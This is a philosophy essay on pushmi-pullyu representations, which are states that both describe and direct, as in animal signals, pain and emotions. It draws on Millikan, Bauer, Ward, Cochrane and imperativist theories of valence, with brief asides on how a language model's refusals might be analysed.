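Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states are equally likely, the signal matches the state 95% of the time, and the act follows the signal 90% of the time. Then:

- information about the state = 1 − *h*(0.95) = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits
- information about the act = 1 − *h*(0.90) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The signal is informative about both, as we would expect of a PPR. If the receiver starts to choose acts at random, the signal still matches the state 95% of the time, so it still carries 0.71 bits about it. But its information about the act drops to zero, because *h*(0.5) is 1.

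The two figures measure only correlation, not descriptive and directive content, and a signal can be correlated with an act that it does nothing to cause. Suppose the receiver never notices the signal but sees the state directly and chooses the right act 95% of the time. If the sender and receiver make their mistakes independently, the signal and the act will agree 90.5% of the time, because both follow the state. The signal then carries about 0.55 bits about the act, slightly more than when the receiver was using it.

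An experimenter can rule this out by changing the signal while the state stays the same, for example by playing a recorded food call where there is no food. If chicks come running, the call has an effect on them. This doesn't establish that the call's function is to bring them, because function in Millikan's sense depends on the call's past effects. If an illness made every chick run about at random, the call would carry no information about what they do, but its function would still be to bring them to food. The drop to zero in the example could therefore be due to a faulty receiver, with the signal's directive content intact.

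The figures also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Imagine eight equally likely situations, four of which put a hand at risk in different ways. A pain signal occurs only in those four and always leads the animal to protect the hand. The signal carries 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the situation and the 1 bit needed to identify the act, so by this measure it looks mainly imperative. But if we sort the eight situations into "hand at risk" and "hand safe", the signal also identifies the state perfectly, and it looks like a PPR. Requests to a language model raise the same problem. Harmful requests vary widely, while refusal is one kind of response, so a signal that leads to refusals will look more like a pure instruction if we count each kind of harmful request as a separate state than if we count "harmful" as a single state.

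*Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) also questions how closely pain is connected to action. It argues that no command is both necessary and sufficient for the experience of pain, as imperative theories themselves require. It extends the criticism to "impure" versions of the theory, which add a description to the command and so come close to treating pain as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

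### Using one half without the other

Another approach is to look for animals that use half of a signal's content. Mark Bauer takes it in *The Explanatory Breadth of Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2020), and Hatzimoysis (2024), in *Valent Representation*, summarizes the cases. Bauer finds PPRs easiest to defend in very simple organisms:

- When an herbivore attacks a wild lima bean, the plant's leaves release a chemical into the air. Other leaves on the plant, and on its neighbors, respond by releasing sugar. The sugar attracts ants, which defend the leaves. The chemical's content would be roughly "there is an herbivore here, start defending".
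- A tellinid clam feeds most efficiently near the surface of the sand, where shore crabs can reach it. When it detects chemical traces of crabs feeding on other clams, it burrows deeper, and when the traces fade it comes back up.
- Some bacteria carry a spiked tube with which they inject toxins into other cells. A bacterium that detects damage to its outer envelope strikes back in the direction of the attack. If it bursts, what it releases raises the defenses of the bacteria around it.

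These organisms seem too simple to reason from a fact and a goal, so one state probably has to both describe and direct. Biological accounts define signals as products of natural selection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication*. Crabs presumably did not evolve to warn clams that they are eating other clams, so the traces in the water are a by-product of feeding rather than a signal. If the clam has a PPR, it is more likely to be an internal state that the traces cause than the traces themselves.

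More complex animals can do things that require the descriptive and directive contents to be separate. Hatzimoysis lists three, which we can illustrate with the hen's food call. A chick might check whether the call is true by looking for grain before it sets off. A hen might check whether her call has succeeded by seeing whether the chicks have arrived, and call again if they haven't. A chick might also reject the instruction but keep the information, by staying where it is when the hen calls and going to the place where she found food in the afternoon.

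Bauer's argument depends on a comparison with logic. From "there is grain here and you should come", a reasoner can infer "there is grain here" and use that alone, for instance to predict that rats will visit tonight. An animal that can similarly use the information about the grain alone has a representation of the grain that works without the instruction. A PPR is by definition not a combination of two representations, so Bauer concludes that if an animal can detach one half of a state and use it, the state was a conjunction. An animal may still reason with a PPR, as long as the reasoning doesn't split it.

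This conclusion is a little too strong. A chick that returns in the afternoon is using a memory, which it may have formed when it heard the call. That memory is purely descriptive, but the state that made other chicks run in the morning might still have been undivided. To show that a state was a conjunction, we would need evidence that the same state both supplied the information and gave the instruction. Bauer's definition is also stricter than Millikan's. Millikan counts intentions as PPRs even though people reason from the descriptive side of an intention, while Bauer thinks PPRs explain little or nothing about human thought.

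Some of the three abilities are better evidence than others. Checking a signal's truth might require only a mechanism that responds when two conditions hold at once. A chick that runs only if it both hears the call and sees grain could work like this, without comparing a claim with the facts. In the bees that ignore a dance pointing to a large body of water, a similar mechanism could block the response. An animal that rejects the instruction and later uses the information for something else is much harder to explain unless it has a separate description.

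Hatzimoysis lists paper wasps, rattlesnakes, canyon wrens, frogs and prairie dogs as animals that regularly do these things, but doesn't say which animal passes which test or how. The source cited for rattlesnakes is a chapter on how ground squirrels assess their predators, so the squirrels are probably the animals that do the checking. Hatzimoysis also argues more generally that most animals receive information through several senses and have to check it for consistency before they act, which gives them a reason to keep facts separate from responses. Hatzimoysis therefore rejects the usual examples of PPRs, including the bee's dance, some birdsong and the vervets' alarm calls. The argument makes PPRs less likely in these animals, but an animal that checks some information carefully could still have a few fast pathways that skip the checking.

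### One outcome, several behaviors

The opposite worry about lima beans and clams is that their states may be too simple to represent anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey poses the Job Description Challenge, which is to explain what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. He argues that responding reliably to something isn't enough, since the immune system responds reliably to infections without representing them. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks the same question about states that shape what a system does.

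Ward calls a state a trigger if it reliably causes one specific behavior without representing anything to be done. For example, the heart's contractions reliably send nutrients around the body, but nobody would say that the heart tells the blood to deliver them. Similarly, when a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. We can explain this completely by describing the cell, the chemical it releases and the muscle, without saying that the cell commands the muscle to contract.

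A state in the premotor cortex can lead a monkey to grasp an object through different movements. The monkey may use different fingers, start with its hand in different positions, or adjust its grip because the object is slippery. If we described only the movements, we would miss that they all end with the object in the monkey's hand. Ward thinks it is useful to say that a state represents an outcome when this helps explain how the system reaches that outcome under varying conditions.

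On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must make a specific causal contribution to an outcome, meaning roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Second, it must be decouplable from any particular behavior, so that it can bring about the outcome in different ways. Parts of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced fail the first condition as representations of throwing a ball, because people need balance for many activities besides throwing. The motoneuron fails the second because it can make the muscle contract in only one way.

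A state can be decouplable even if it has always led to the same behavior. If a monkey has always grasped with the same movement but would use another after losing a finger, its premotor state is still decouplable. Watching normal behavior is therefore not enough to apply Ward's test. An experimenter has to prevent the usual behavior and see whether the animal uses another.

The test requires a principled way to count behaviors. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats per minute, and if these are two behaviors, the heart has several ways to circulate blood and seems to qualify as a representation. Ward offers two replies. The purpose of an explanation might determine which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation would depend on what someone is trying to explain. Alternatively, two behaviors might count as different only if the mechanism that uses the state treats them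 as different. Ward admits that this second reply may be circular, because we may need to know how the mechanism responds before we can tell which behaviors it distinguishes. Theories of perception that require a state to stay the same across different stimuli face the same problem, since we can divide stimuli just as finely.

Ward's test appears to contradict the signaling models, in which a signal is more directive the more closely it determines the receiver's act. Ward replies that these models assume that a signal is a representation and are used only to classify its content. If a tight link to behavior were enough to make something a directive representation, the heart would qualify. The two approaches are also compatible if we distinguish an outcome from the behavior that produces it. A directive state can be tightly linked to an outcome but only loosely linked to any particular movement.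 In the farm example, the outcome of "sandbags" is full sandbags by the river, and Ana can use a shovel or a bucket to fill them.

### Between a trigger and a description

Few states could pass both Bauer's and Ward's tests for PPRs. The lima bean's chemical seems undivided, but if its only effect on a leaf is to release sugar, it is a trigger by Ward's standard. The bacterium looks more flexible because it aims its attack according to the damage, but each kind of damage may still lead to only one response. Millikan likewise emphasizes that a chick's path varies with the location of the call, but to pass Ward's test, a chick that hears the same call from the same place would have to reach the food in different ways, for example by going around a gate that has blown shut.

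Bauer also doubts that the simplest cases are full representations, and calls the PPR a borderline representation at best because it works without inference. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is at the other extreme, since it can contribute to almost any action but directs none. If a state must be flexible to be a representation, and flexibility comes from combining facts with goals, then every state is either a trigger or part of a system that reasons with separate descriptions and directives.

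The most promising solution is that a PPR can be flexible about means while its goal stays fixed. Ward explicitly allows for states that both carry information and shape behavior, and treats the bee's dance as directive because it brings bees to a particular place, however they have to adjust their flight to the wind. Ward also imagines an animal with a state that sends it back to its birthplace to mate, swimming if it is in water and flying if it is in the air. A simple switch could select between the two, so the animal wouldn't have to reason about how to get home. If the state also had the function of occurring only when the mating season had begun, it would be a good candidate for a PPR, with the content "it is time to mate, go home".

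Carolyn Price's *Functions in Mind* (2001) suggests an objection. Price holds that a system can represent goals only if it can infer which movement will achieve them in the circumstances. A bee that allows for the wind would then be making a practical inference by combining a goal with a fact. But a bee could also correct its course by feedback, turning right whenever it drifts left. It would need some information about its drift, but it wouldn't need to represent the wind or work out a plan. Two of Ward's own examples show flexibility, but only the first clearly involves practical inference. A person who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner may think about whether to go to the shop or ask a neighbor, whereas a hand that tightens on a slippery cup adjusts without any such thought.

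Feedback raises a different difficulty. A mechanism that keeps correcting until it reaches its goal is in some sense checking whether an instruction has succeeded, which is one of the abilities Bauer takes as evidence of a conjunction. If every such check counted, no PPR could guide behavior by feedback. It seems better to count a check only if it makes the instruction available for some other purpose. A hand that stops closing when it has hold of the cup is just completing the movement, whereas a hen that notices her chicks have not come and looks for them is using the failure of her call to decide what to do next.

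A skeptic could also say that the animal returning to its birthplace has two triggers, one for water and one for air. The best reply is to test the animal on a route that neither evolution nor learning has prepared it for. A fixed list of responses will fail there, but a mechanism that reduces the distance to a goal may find a new way. If the animal succeeds, a list of triggers would be an unlikely explanation, though this would not prove that the state is a PPR.

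The alternatives predict different results when an experimenter changes the situation:

| Kind of state | If the usual behavior is blocked | If the receiver's goals change | Can the receiver use the information for something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The outcome fails | The same behavior occurs | No |
| Pure description | Behavior depends on the receiver's goals | The state contributes to a different outcome | Yes |
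| Pure directive | Another behavior brings about the outcome | The state still favors the same outcome | It describes nothing |
| Conjunction of the two | Another behavior brings about the outcome | The receiver can drop the instruction and keep the information | Yes |
| PPR | Another behavior brings about the outcome | The state favors the same outcome or has no effect | No |

The last column follows Bauer's definition. On Millikan's looser definition, a PPR such as an intention can also supply a premise for other reasoning, which makes it much harder to distinguish from a conjunction.

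Tests that vary an animal's goals also need careful interpretation. If a well-fed chick ignores the food call, this doesn't show that the call only describes, because hunger might switch the response on and off without giving the chick a separate goal to reason with. A more informative test would make the chick thirsty and put water beside the grain. If the call brought the chick to the water, the chick would be using the information for a new purpose. If the chick came only for food, or didn't come at all, the call could still be a pushmi-pullyu representation.

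None of the three changes in the table directly tests for descriptive content, and a pure directive can give the same results as a PPR for the first two. For example, the flexibility of the premotor state for grasping is good evidence that it directs the hand, but the state might not describe the object. To show that it is a PPR, we would also need evidence that it has the function of occurring when there is something within reach to grasp, and that the grasp normally succeeds because there is. Ward's account leaves this open because it is about directive content and relies on what a state can cause, whereas Millikan's definitions of descriptive and directive content both require a function.

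Applying these tests to a language model requires deciding what counts as a different behavior. A model can decline a request with an apology, a flat refusal, or an offer to help with something safer, in French or English. A state that leads to all of these could meet Ward's condition if they are different behaviors that achieve one outcome, but it might be a trigger for refusing if they are one behavior in different words. Ward's second reply suggests looking at the parts of the model that use the state, to see whether they adapt the refusal to the conversation or only start a standard response that other parts put into words.

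## Emotions read as states that describe and direct

Someone who steps off a curb and hears a horn usually jumps back before thinking anything through. Their fear seems to register the danger and direct them to escape at the same time, without their having to consult a separate wish to stay alive. This makes fear look more like the hen's call than like a belief about an umbrella. If fear works this way, Millikan's idea applies to a large part of human mental life.

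Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, sorts theories of emotion into three main families. Feeling theories identify fear with the experience of bodily changes such as a racing heart, and have trouble explaining why fear of a bear is about the bear and not the heart. Motivational theories identify fear with a tendency to act, in this case to get away and stay safe. Evaluative theories identify it with something like a judgment or perception of danger. Fear of something harmless is a kind of mistake and ought to go away, which suggests that fear describes, but fear also seems to direct, since it interrupts whatever a person is doing and pushes them to act. Some motivational theorists, such as Andrea Scarantino, therefore accept that emotions have both directions of fit. They have another reason to do so, because people keep away from what disgusts them as well as from what frightens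 them. An instruction to keep away would not distinguish fear from disgust unless the two emotions also presented their objects differently, as dangerous or as contaminated.

### A state that regulates what it detects

In *The Emotional Mind*, Cochrane (2018) bases a theory of emotion on states that both describe and direct. A "valent representation" detects some condition and, with no other representation in between, triggers a response that tends to increase or decrease that condition. "Valent" means positive or negative. Cochrane names Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs) as an inspiration and, like her, starts with creatures much simpler than humans.

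In *Precis of The Emotional Mind*, Cochrane gives a reason to believe in pushmi-pullyu states that doesn't depend on emotion. According to success semantics, a state represents whatever makes actions based on it succeed. For example, a state is about a chair if it enables someone to sit on the chair. But to sit down, a person must both perceive the chair and want to sit, so neither the perception nor the desire could have content until both existed. Cochrane finds it implausible that the first states with content came in such pairs. A single state that both describes and directs would avoid this problem.

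His basic example is a creature with a heat detector. As the heat rises, the detector becomes more active, and this makes the creature move backward. Less heat then reaches it, so the detector quiets down and the movement stops. A loop for food works the other way. When food runs low, a detector becomes more active and triggers feeding, which eventually shuts the detector off. Hunger, which is hard to classify on Millikan's theory, is therefore a standard case on this one. In general, a creature X valently represents Y if and only if:

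1. X is alive.
2. Y is a type of object or property.
3. A sign of Y, such as the smell of food, raises or lowers activity in a detector inside X.
4. The detector's activity triggers a specific response, which is physically distinct from the detector.
5. The response can reduce Y's present capacity to set off that response through the detector.

Cochrane says a state represents all and only the conditions its response can regulate. Suppose a chemical spreads evenly through the water and irritates the creature's heat detector. The creature backs away, but this doesn't help because the chemical is everywhere. Backing away can regulate heat but not the chemical, so the state still represents heat and this is a false alarm.

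Papineau identifies a state's content with the condition that allows a behavior to achieve its biological purpose, while Cochrane identifies it with the condition the behavior can change. But a behavior often changes several things together. A creature that retreats from the smell of a predator reduces the smell and also gets farther from the predator. Condition 3 distinguishes a sign from its object, but the loop regulates both, and nothing in the loop itself makes the predator the object. We could add that retreating helped the creature's ancestors only because predators were around, but then we would be using Millikan's notion of function to determine the content.

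In a review of *The Emotional Mind*, Klein raises two other difficulties. When blood pressure falls, the body releases the hormone aldosterone. This makes the kidneys retain sodium, which raises the pressure again. The loop seems to meet all five conditions, though it is odd to say that it represents anything. Ward's requirement that a directive state be able to reach its outcome through different behaviors might exclude the hormone, but it would also exclude the heat detector, which can only make the creature back away. Klein also points out that some simple control systems neither approach nor avoid anything. A hungry roundworm searches at random, and is as likely to move away from a given bit of food as toward it. This search does find food, but it doesn't fit neatly into a scheme with only positive and negative responses.

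### From heat to fear

Cochrane builds fear from the heat loop, which is not itself an emotion, by adding a second detector that becomes active when a harm's presence is increasing. A faint but strengthening smell can activate it, so the creature can leave before the harm is close enough to trigger the basic loop. Emotions in general are valent representations of a contrast between the present situation and some other one. Fear contrasts the present with a coming harm, jealousy contrasts one's own situation with someone else's good fortune, and regret contrasts what happened with what might have happened. Detecting such contrasts takes memory or imagination, but the response still follows automatically.

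Neither of these loops includes a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. For that, Cochrane thinks, a creature needs a further state that monitors both the harm or benefit and the creature's own response to it. He proposes the formula

affect = response × object

where "affect" is the intensity of the feeling, "response" is the detected strength of the response, and "object" is the detected degree to which the harm or benefit is present. If either is zero, there is no feeling. Pain is then a sign of failure, because the creature is trying to avoid a harm that is still there. Cochrane offers the formula as a hypothesis and hopes that experiments will confirm it. If it is right, a state can describe and direct without feeling like anything.

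### The argument from emotional behavior

Philosophers who think that emotions only describe usually explain emotional action by adding a desire. Sheredos (2009), in *Motivating Emotional Content*, illustrates this with an example from Peter Goldie. Jim insults Jane, who stews, decides to get revenge and hits him. Her action fits the usual pattern of practical inference because she wants revenge and believes that hitting Jim will provide it. But Sheredos argues that other emotional behaviors, which he calls "irruptive", don't fit this pattern. Jane might lash out the moment Jim speaks, without forming any plan. If her anger only described Jim as offensive, it wouldn't explain why she hit him. Sheredos concludes that emotions represent "the-way-the-world-is-and-should-be-dealt-with".

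Sheredos explains the directive side using the work of the philosopher Élisabeth Pacherie, who draws on the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory that emotions are states of readiness for particular kinds of action. Sheredos says this directive content can't be separated from the descriptive content. He thinks appraisal theories, on which emotions depend on how a person assesses a situation, already implicitly treat the two as one.

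The argument shows that Jane did not deliberate, but not that her anger has two contents. A purely descriptive state could set off the blow through a fixed connection, or it could cause a separate urge to hit. Appraisal theories don't settle the matter either. In the psychologist Richard Lazarus's version, as Tappolet describes it, the tendency to act is one of the appraisal's effects. Carruthers's account of the hiker and the bear has the same structure. Both treat the assessment and the urge as two states, however quickly one follows the other.

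Hufendiek (2016), in *Embodied Emotions*, tries to close this gap by making the body's preparation for action part of how a person grasps the danger. On her view, a frightened person perceives a danger by getting ready to flee, rather than perceiving it first and getting ready afterward, and what they perceive is a "danger-to-be-avoided". She calls emotions embodied, action-oriented representations, and takes them to be about affordances in Gibson's sense. Fear is a better candidate for directive content than the sight of a cluttered room, because a danger-to-be-avoided favors one kind of response, getting away.

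Hufendiek supports her view with experiments in which changes to the body alter an emotion. Stepper and Strack (1993) had people sit upright or slumped and then told them they had done well on a task. Those sitting slumped felt less proud. Hufendiek takes such findings to show that emotions work in feedback loops rather than running in one direction from perception through evaluation to action. The findings are evidence against a strictly one-way process, but they don't show that the evaluation and the readiness to act are a single state, because two separate states can also influence each other.

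### Are such states too simple for humans?

Hatzimoysis accepts that lima beans, clams and bacteria fit Cochrane's theory, but thinks that PPRs explain very little about more complex animals. If so, Cochrane has based a theory of human emotion on a kind of state that humans hardly have. Hatzimoysis adds that the usual examples involve only one sense and one quality, such as heat. Valent representation may also fit emotion suspiciously well, since its definition includes every feature a theory of emotion needs. Hatzimoysis credits Cochrane with seeing this problem and looking for independent support, but doubts that PPRs can provide it.

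In the same journal, Cochrane's *Replies to Hatzimoysis, Hufendiek and Sievers, Majeed, Gerrans, and Whiting* (2024) defends the plausibility of automatic responses to representational content. The theory can also accommodate the point about the senses, because Cochrane allows the detection stage to be as complex as necessary. A hiker may combine a shape, a noise and a half-remembered warning before registering a threat, and the response can still be automatic from there. The hiker will also have ordinary beliefs about the bear and can use them to warn other people. This shows that humans have more than PPRs, which no one denies, but not that the hiker's fear is a belief joined to a desire.

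A problem with this answer is that if perception and memory have already described the bear, fear may only be a response to that description and describe nothing itself. The best evidence that fear does describe something is that it can be wrong when a person's beliefs are right. A visitor who knows that the bear is behind thick glass may still be afraid of it. The visitor's beliefs are correct, so any mistake about danger must be in the fear.

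Hatzimoysis also allows that valent representations may not be PPRs, in which case the objection might not affect them. That would save Cochrane's theory, but emotions would no longer be an example of Millikan's idea.

### Function without content

Hutto (2012), in *Truly Enactive Emotion*, agrees that evolution has set up basic emotions to respond to certain things in certain ways, but denies that they have any content. A state can be reliably caused by danger, prepare the body to flee, and have been selected for doing both, without representing anything as dangerous. Hutto thinks a state with content must have the function of indicating how things are, not just of guiding a response, a standard he borrows from Ramsey's Job Description Challenge. On his view, fear without content is still directed at things in the world, but it is neither true nor false.

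Matthew Ratcliffe objected that a related theory would apply equally well to smoke alarms. Hutto replies that devices such as thermostats are not living systems that maintain themselves, and that humans respond to different things and in different ways. He also restricts the claim to basic emotions and accepts that humans have more sophisticated ways of dealing with the world that do involve content.

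Hufendiek objects that this reduces fear to something like the eyeblink reflex. A blink also has a reliable cause and a typical effect, and was selected for producing that effect, but fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation. Hutto can partly explain this, since a blink that keeps nothing out fails at its function, and fear of a harmless dog could fail in the same way without being false. Hufendiek's example of a document left on a public computer is harder for him to explain. Someone who is afraid that another user will delete the document will be relieved to find it there the next day, and sad or angry if it is gone. The fear seems connected to these later feelings because it was about a particular possibility. But Hutto could say that this fear isn't a basic emotion, because it depends on knowing about computers and files.

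A better reason to distinguish fear from a blink is that fear can protect a person in several ways. Tappolet explains that each of Frijda's action tendencies covers a variety of actions with one goal. A frightened person who can't run may hide, or may fight if hiding is impossible too. Ward requires this kind of flexibility of a directive representation, and the eyeblink lacks it. This flexibility doesn't answer Hutto's doubts about descriptive content. If a frightened person chooses between running and hiding by reasoning about the surroundings, other representations also help determine the action, though fear might still supply the goal without fixing how to reach it.

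### Emotions with nothing to do

Some emotions don't seem to direct anything in particular. Tappolet mentions joy at winning a race, which need not lead to goal-directed action, and grief, which tends to make people do less. Frijda and Scarantino reply that these emotions have very general goals, such as relating to the world for joy and not relating to it for grief. But almost anything a happy person does is a way of relating to the world. Ward's account requires a directive state to make a specific contribution to an outcome, and it is hard to see what that outcome would be here.

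Cochrane gives sadness a more definite direction. A person who loses something they are attached to first tends to try to get it back. They then register that this can't succeed, so they suppress the response and look for compensation. Someone who feels able to recover the loss becomes angry instead. In the film *Brokeback Mountain*, Ennis embraces the shirt of his dead lover, Jack. Cochrane sees in this both the pull toward Jack and the knowledge that Jack is gone. In grief, the attachment is to a unique person, who can't be brought back or replaced. The mourner has to learn slowly to stop seeking that person, and Cochrane thinks the stages of grief correspond to changes in strategy.

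This description of mourning is believable, but it fits badly with Cochrane's definition. Millikan's account allows directives that can never be satisfied, like the desire to square the circle. Cochrane's condition 5, however, requires a response that can reduce its object's capacity to set it off, and searching cannot undo a death. Learning to stop seeking weakens the response, but by changing the mourner. If the object of a state is whatever its response can regulate, grief would be about the mourner's own seeking and not about the person who died. Cochrane could answer that searching belongs to a type of response that ends many separations, as when a parent finds a lost child. He would then be relying on what the response achieves on other occasions, which again brings his view close to Millikan's.

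Sadness also has too many parts to be a PPR. It involves a representation of the loss, a response to it, and a representation of that response as inadequate. The initial pull toward the lost person might be a PPR by itself.

Regret and relief are about things that have already happened. Someone who regrets missing a train may leave earlier next time, but this takes memory and planning, and someone relieved by a clear test result may have nothing left to do. Tappolet adds compassion for Anna Karenina, whom no reader can help. Together with joy and grief, these cases make it very unlikely that every emotion is a PPR. But fear of an oncoming car, disgust at rotten food and a flash of anger could still be PPRs, because a definite kind of response follows each at once. The double reading is therefore plausible for simple affective reactions, including those within more complex emotions.

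Fear still directs a person who resists it. Cochrane imagines someone who wants to run away before an important speech, realizes that running could destroy their reputation, and stays. In his description, two systems protect what the person cares about, and one overrides the other. The fear's directive goes unsatisfied, as the hen's call does when her chicks stay put, but the speaker still feels the urge to run.

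A fear with no tendency to prompt action would be a more serious problem for the double reading. Cochrane notes that a response like running begins with instructions from the brain and a faster heartbeat, so a person can interrupt it well before they move. Such preparation can reasonably count as part of the response. But if defenders of the double reading refuse to call anything fear unless it includes some preparation, they make the link between fear and action true by definition.

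Independent evidence on whether fear is one state or two might resemble the evidence from pain asymbolia. People with this condition can identify a sensation as pain but do not experience it as bad, and Cochrane concludes that the unpleasantness of pain is distinct from its representation of damage to the body. If some people registered danger in the way that fear does, with the same false alarms at bears behind glass, but had no tendency to protect themselves, that would be some evidence that ordinary fear combines two states. It would not be conclusive, because damage to the mechanisms that respond to fear could have the same effect even if fear were a single state.

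## Does driving behavior make a state about value?

Suppose fear of a bear is a single state that both describes and directs. It could describe only that a bear is close and direct the person to get away, and neither content presents the bear as bad. We need a further reason to think the fear presents the bear as dangerous, and the most direct one is what fear makes people do. If a state's content depends on how its consumer uses it, as Millikan and Papineau hold, then perhaps a state that drives flight must present its object as worth fleeing.

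### From fleeing to danger

Suppose an animal has an internal state that makes it run. Running uses energy and interrupts feeding, so it benefits the animal only when there is something worth running from. By Papineau's recipe, the state therefore represents danger. Danger is one way of being bad for the animal, so the state has evaluative content, and it has that content because of the behavior it drives.

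But "a predator is near" explains the success of running just as well. Papineau imagines clouds and airplanes also setting off the vervets' eagle alarm. The vervets' response narrows the alarm's content by ruling these out, but the remaining content is still a fact about a bird, and a birdwatcher might welcome the same fact.

Millikan's chameleon shows that the gap is general. The state that turns the animal's skin green will hide it only if its surroundings are green. If that state represents anything, it represents green surroundings, and green is neither good nor bad. Every useful response is worth making under some condition. If that alone made the condition evaluative, every pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR) would have evaluative content, including the chameleon's.

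The content of a state that makes an animal run depends on how we describe the purpose of running. Papineau allows purposes narrower than survival. A desire for water fulfills its purpose once water is in the body, even if the stomach is diseased and the drink does no good. A perception that guides a thirsty monkey to a stream therefore represents water, whether or not the water will help the monkey survive. Similarly, if the purpose of running is to put distance between the animal and a predator, the state that causes it represents a predator, but if the purpose is to avoid injury, the state represents danger. The recipe doesn't determine which purpose is the right one, so it yields an evaluative content only if we have already described the purpose as avoiding something bad.

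### What the occasions for flight have in common

A defender can reply that predators are only some of the things worth running from. A rabbit may run from foxes, hawks, grass fires and falling branches, which have no shape, smell or chemistry in common. To explain why running has benefited rabbits on all these occasions, we have to say that each of these things was likely to injure the rabbit. So if the same state sets off flight every time, it represents danger. This argument is persuasive for a state as general as human fear, but much weaker for the vervets' alarm calls, since each call goes with one kind of predator and one response.

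An example in Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* shows how the content of even the vervets' leopard alarm could be close to danger. Monkeys gain nothing by climbing a tree to avoid a leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed, because it is no threat. On a theory that ties content strictly to benefit, the call should therefore mean something like "a carnivore that is hungry or has cubs to feed". Withrington considers this result a mistake, because vervets can't tell a hungry leopard from a full one. But the hungry leopard is the dangerous one, so the more strictly a theory ties content to benefit, the closer the content comes to danger and the less it matches what the animal can recognize.

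Karen Neander raised the same kind of problem in 1995 about male hoverflies. The male's mate detector exists only because of matings with females that were fertile and lived long enough to reproduce, so it ought to represent "fertile females that will not be eaten soon". Millikan replied in *Varieties of Meaning* that the detector would need to be sensitive to recurring natural signs of fertility to represent this, and that no such signs are available to it. Withrington objects that sensitivity in Millikan's sense is only correlation, and that the leopard call did correlate with hungry leopards on the occasions that mattered for selection. A stricter test is whether the animal responds to differences in danger. A vervet that called at a stalking leopard and ignored a sleeping one would more plausibly represent danger than one that called at both.

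Evaluative content doesn't require anyone to mind what is represented; the engineer's judgment about the bridge was evaluative even though it was calm. A skeptic might also object that "likely to injure this animal" is an ordinary biological fact, which a vet could write down without minding it. But a state that presents something as likely to injure the animal still presents it as bad for the animal in that modest sense. The state has this content because of the range of occasions it covers and its sensitivity to what they have in common. There would be less reason to attribute this content to a state that drove flight just as forcefully, but only from foxes.

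### What the producer responds to

Some theories of content give the consumer a much smaller role. Fred Dretske holds, roughly, that a state represents what reliably causes it, if evolution or learning put the state in place to detect that thing. Neander similarly holds that content depends on what the producer has the function of responding to, so on her view the frog's signal represents something small and moving, not food.

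On such producer-based theories, how an animal uses a signal does not settle what the signal represents. Evolution may have kept a detector because of what the animal did with its signals, but their content depends on what the detector is for detecting. Two animals with the same kind of detector could represent the same thing even if one approached it and the other ran away. These theories still allow evaluative content. If fear has the function of detecting danger, it represents danger, whatever it goes on to cause. A mechanism that combines many cues and changes after the animal has been hurt is a much better candidate for having that function than one that responds only to looming shapes.

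Withrington combines the two approaches. The content of a signal must be a condition that makes the receiver's response beneficial and is also one of the signal's normal causes. Spix's disc-winged bats, for example, roost in rolled-up leaves, and a bat inside a leaf calls to guide its group-mates there. The leaf protects them from predators, so a theory based on benefit alone might translate the call as "safe place here". But being inside a leaf prompts the call, and biologists who study these calls describe them as conveying the roost's location. Withrington therefore translates the call as "roost here" and uses safety only to explain why the calls evolved.

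Withrington's main evidence is the way biologists describe animal signals. This is a reasonable check on philosophers' intuitions, because biologists rely on such descriptions to explain what animals do. But the descriptions don't clearly rule out that the calls represent danger. Withrington quotes Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler, whose 1980 experiments established what the vervets' calls do, as writing that the calls "function to designate different classes of external danger". They may have meant "danger" literally or used it as a convenient word for predators.

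### Valence as a command

Imperativists and evaluativists about valence agree that pleasant and unpleasant states affect what we do, but they draw opposite conclusions about value from this. Imperativists hold that valence is a command. Colin Klein's *What the Body Commands* (2015) defends an imperative theory of pain, although Carruthers points out that the theory covers the sensation of pain and leaves its badness unexplained. Manolo Martínez had already applied the idea to the badness in 2011. On Martínez's view, when someone's hand is under scalding water, their experience describes a burning disturbance in the hand and also commands them to make it stop, and the command makes the experience unpleasant. Barlassina and Khan Hayward, in *More of me! Less of me!* (2019), think the command concerns the experience itself, so that an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" and a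 pleasant one "more of me!".

Barlassina and Khan Hayward's best argument is about motivation. The sight of a red apple will lead someone to reach for it only if they want an apple. An unpleasant experience motivates a person without any further desire, and "because it feels bad" fully answers why they want it to end. Barlassina and Khan Hayward's explanation is that someone who properly takes up a command forms a motivation, while taking up a description produces a belief. If they are right, valence can drive behavior without representing anything as good or bad.

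Commands alone don't seem to be enough for valence, though. Barlassina and Khan Hayward argue against Martínez that an itch can command "scratch!" and hunger "eat!", yet hunger does not always feel bad. Their own version, in which unpleasantness commands "less of me!", avoids this problem but has trouble explaining why people stare at a gruesome accident, since the command should make them look away. They could reply that a stronger motive can override a command, as when a marathon runner keeps going despite the pain. But people often say they looked because the scene was so horrible, and Carruthers takes this to show that unpleasantness itself attracts attention.

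*The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) defends imperativism without assuming any particular version of it. The paper offers two rules of thumb. The first is that a state is descriptive if it carries more information about the world than about behavior, directive if it carries more about behavior, and a PPR if it carries the same amount about both. The second is that a state is more likely to be directive the closer it is to action, and the further from the senses, in the chain of processing.

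Martínez and Barlassina apply these rules to an experiment by G. D. Mower (1976), in which people judged how pleasant different temperatures felt. A warm object feels pleasant to someone whose body is too cold and unpleasant to someone who is overheated, so the pleasantness carries little information about the temperature of either the object or the body. It carries a lot of information about behavior, because people seek out what feels pleasant and avoid what doesn't. They conclude that valence is a command and not a description.

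As with pain signals, the conclusion depends on which facts about the world we measure. In a simplified version of the experiment, the body is either too cold or too hot and the object is either warm or cool, and all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose that the object feels pleasant whenever it would bring the body back toward its normal temperature, and unpleasant otherwise. The valence then carries:

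- 0 bits about the temperature of the object, taken alone
- 0 bits about the temperature of the body, taken alone
- 1 bit about whether the object would help the body

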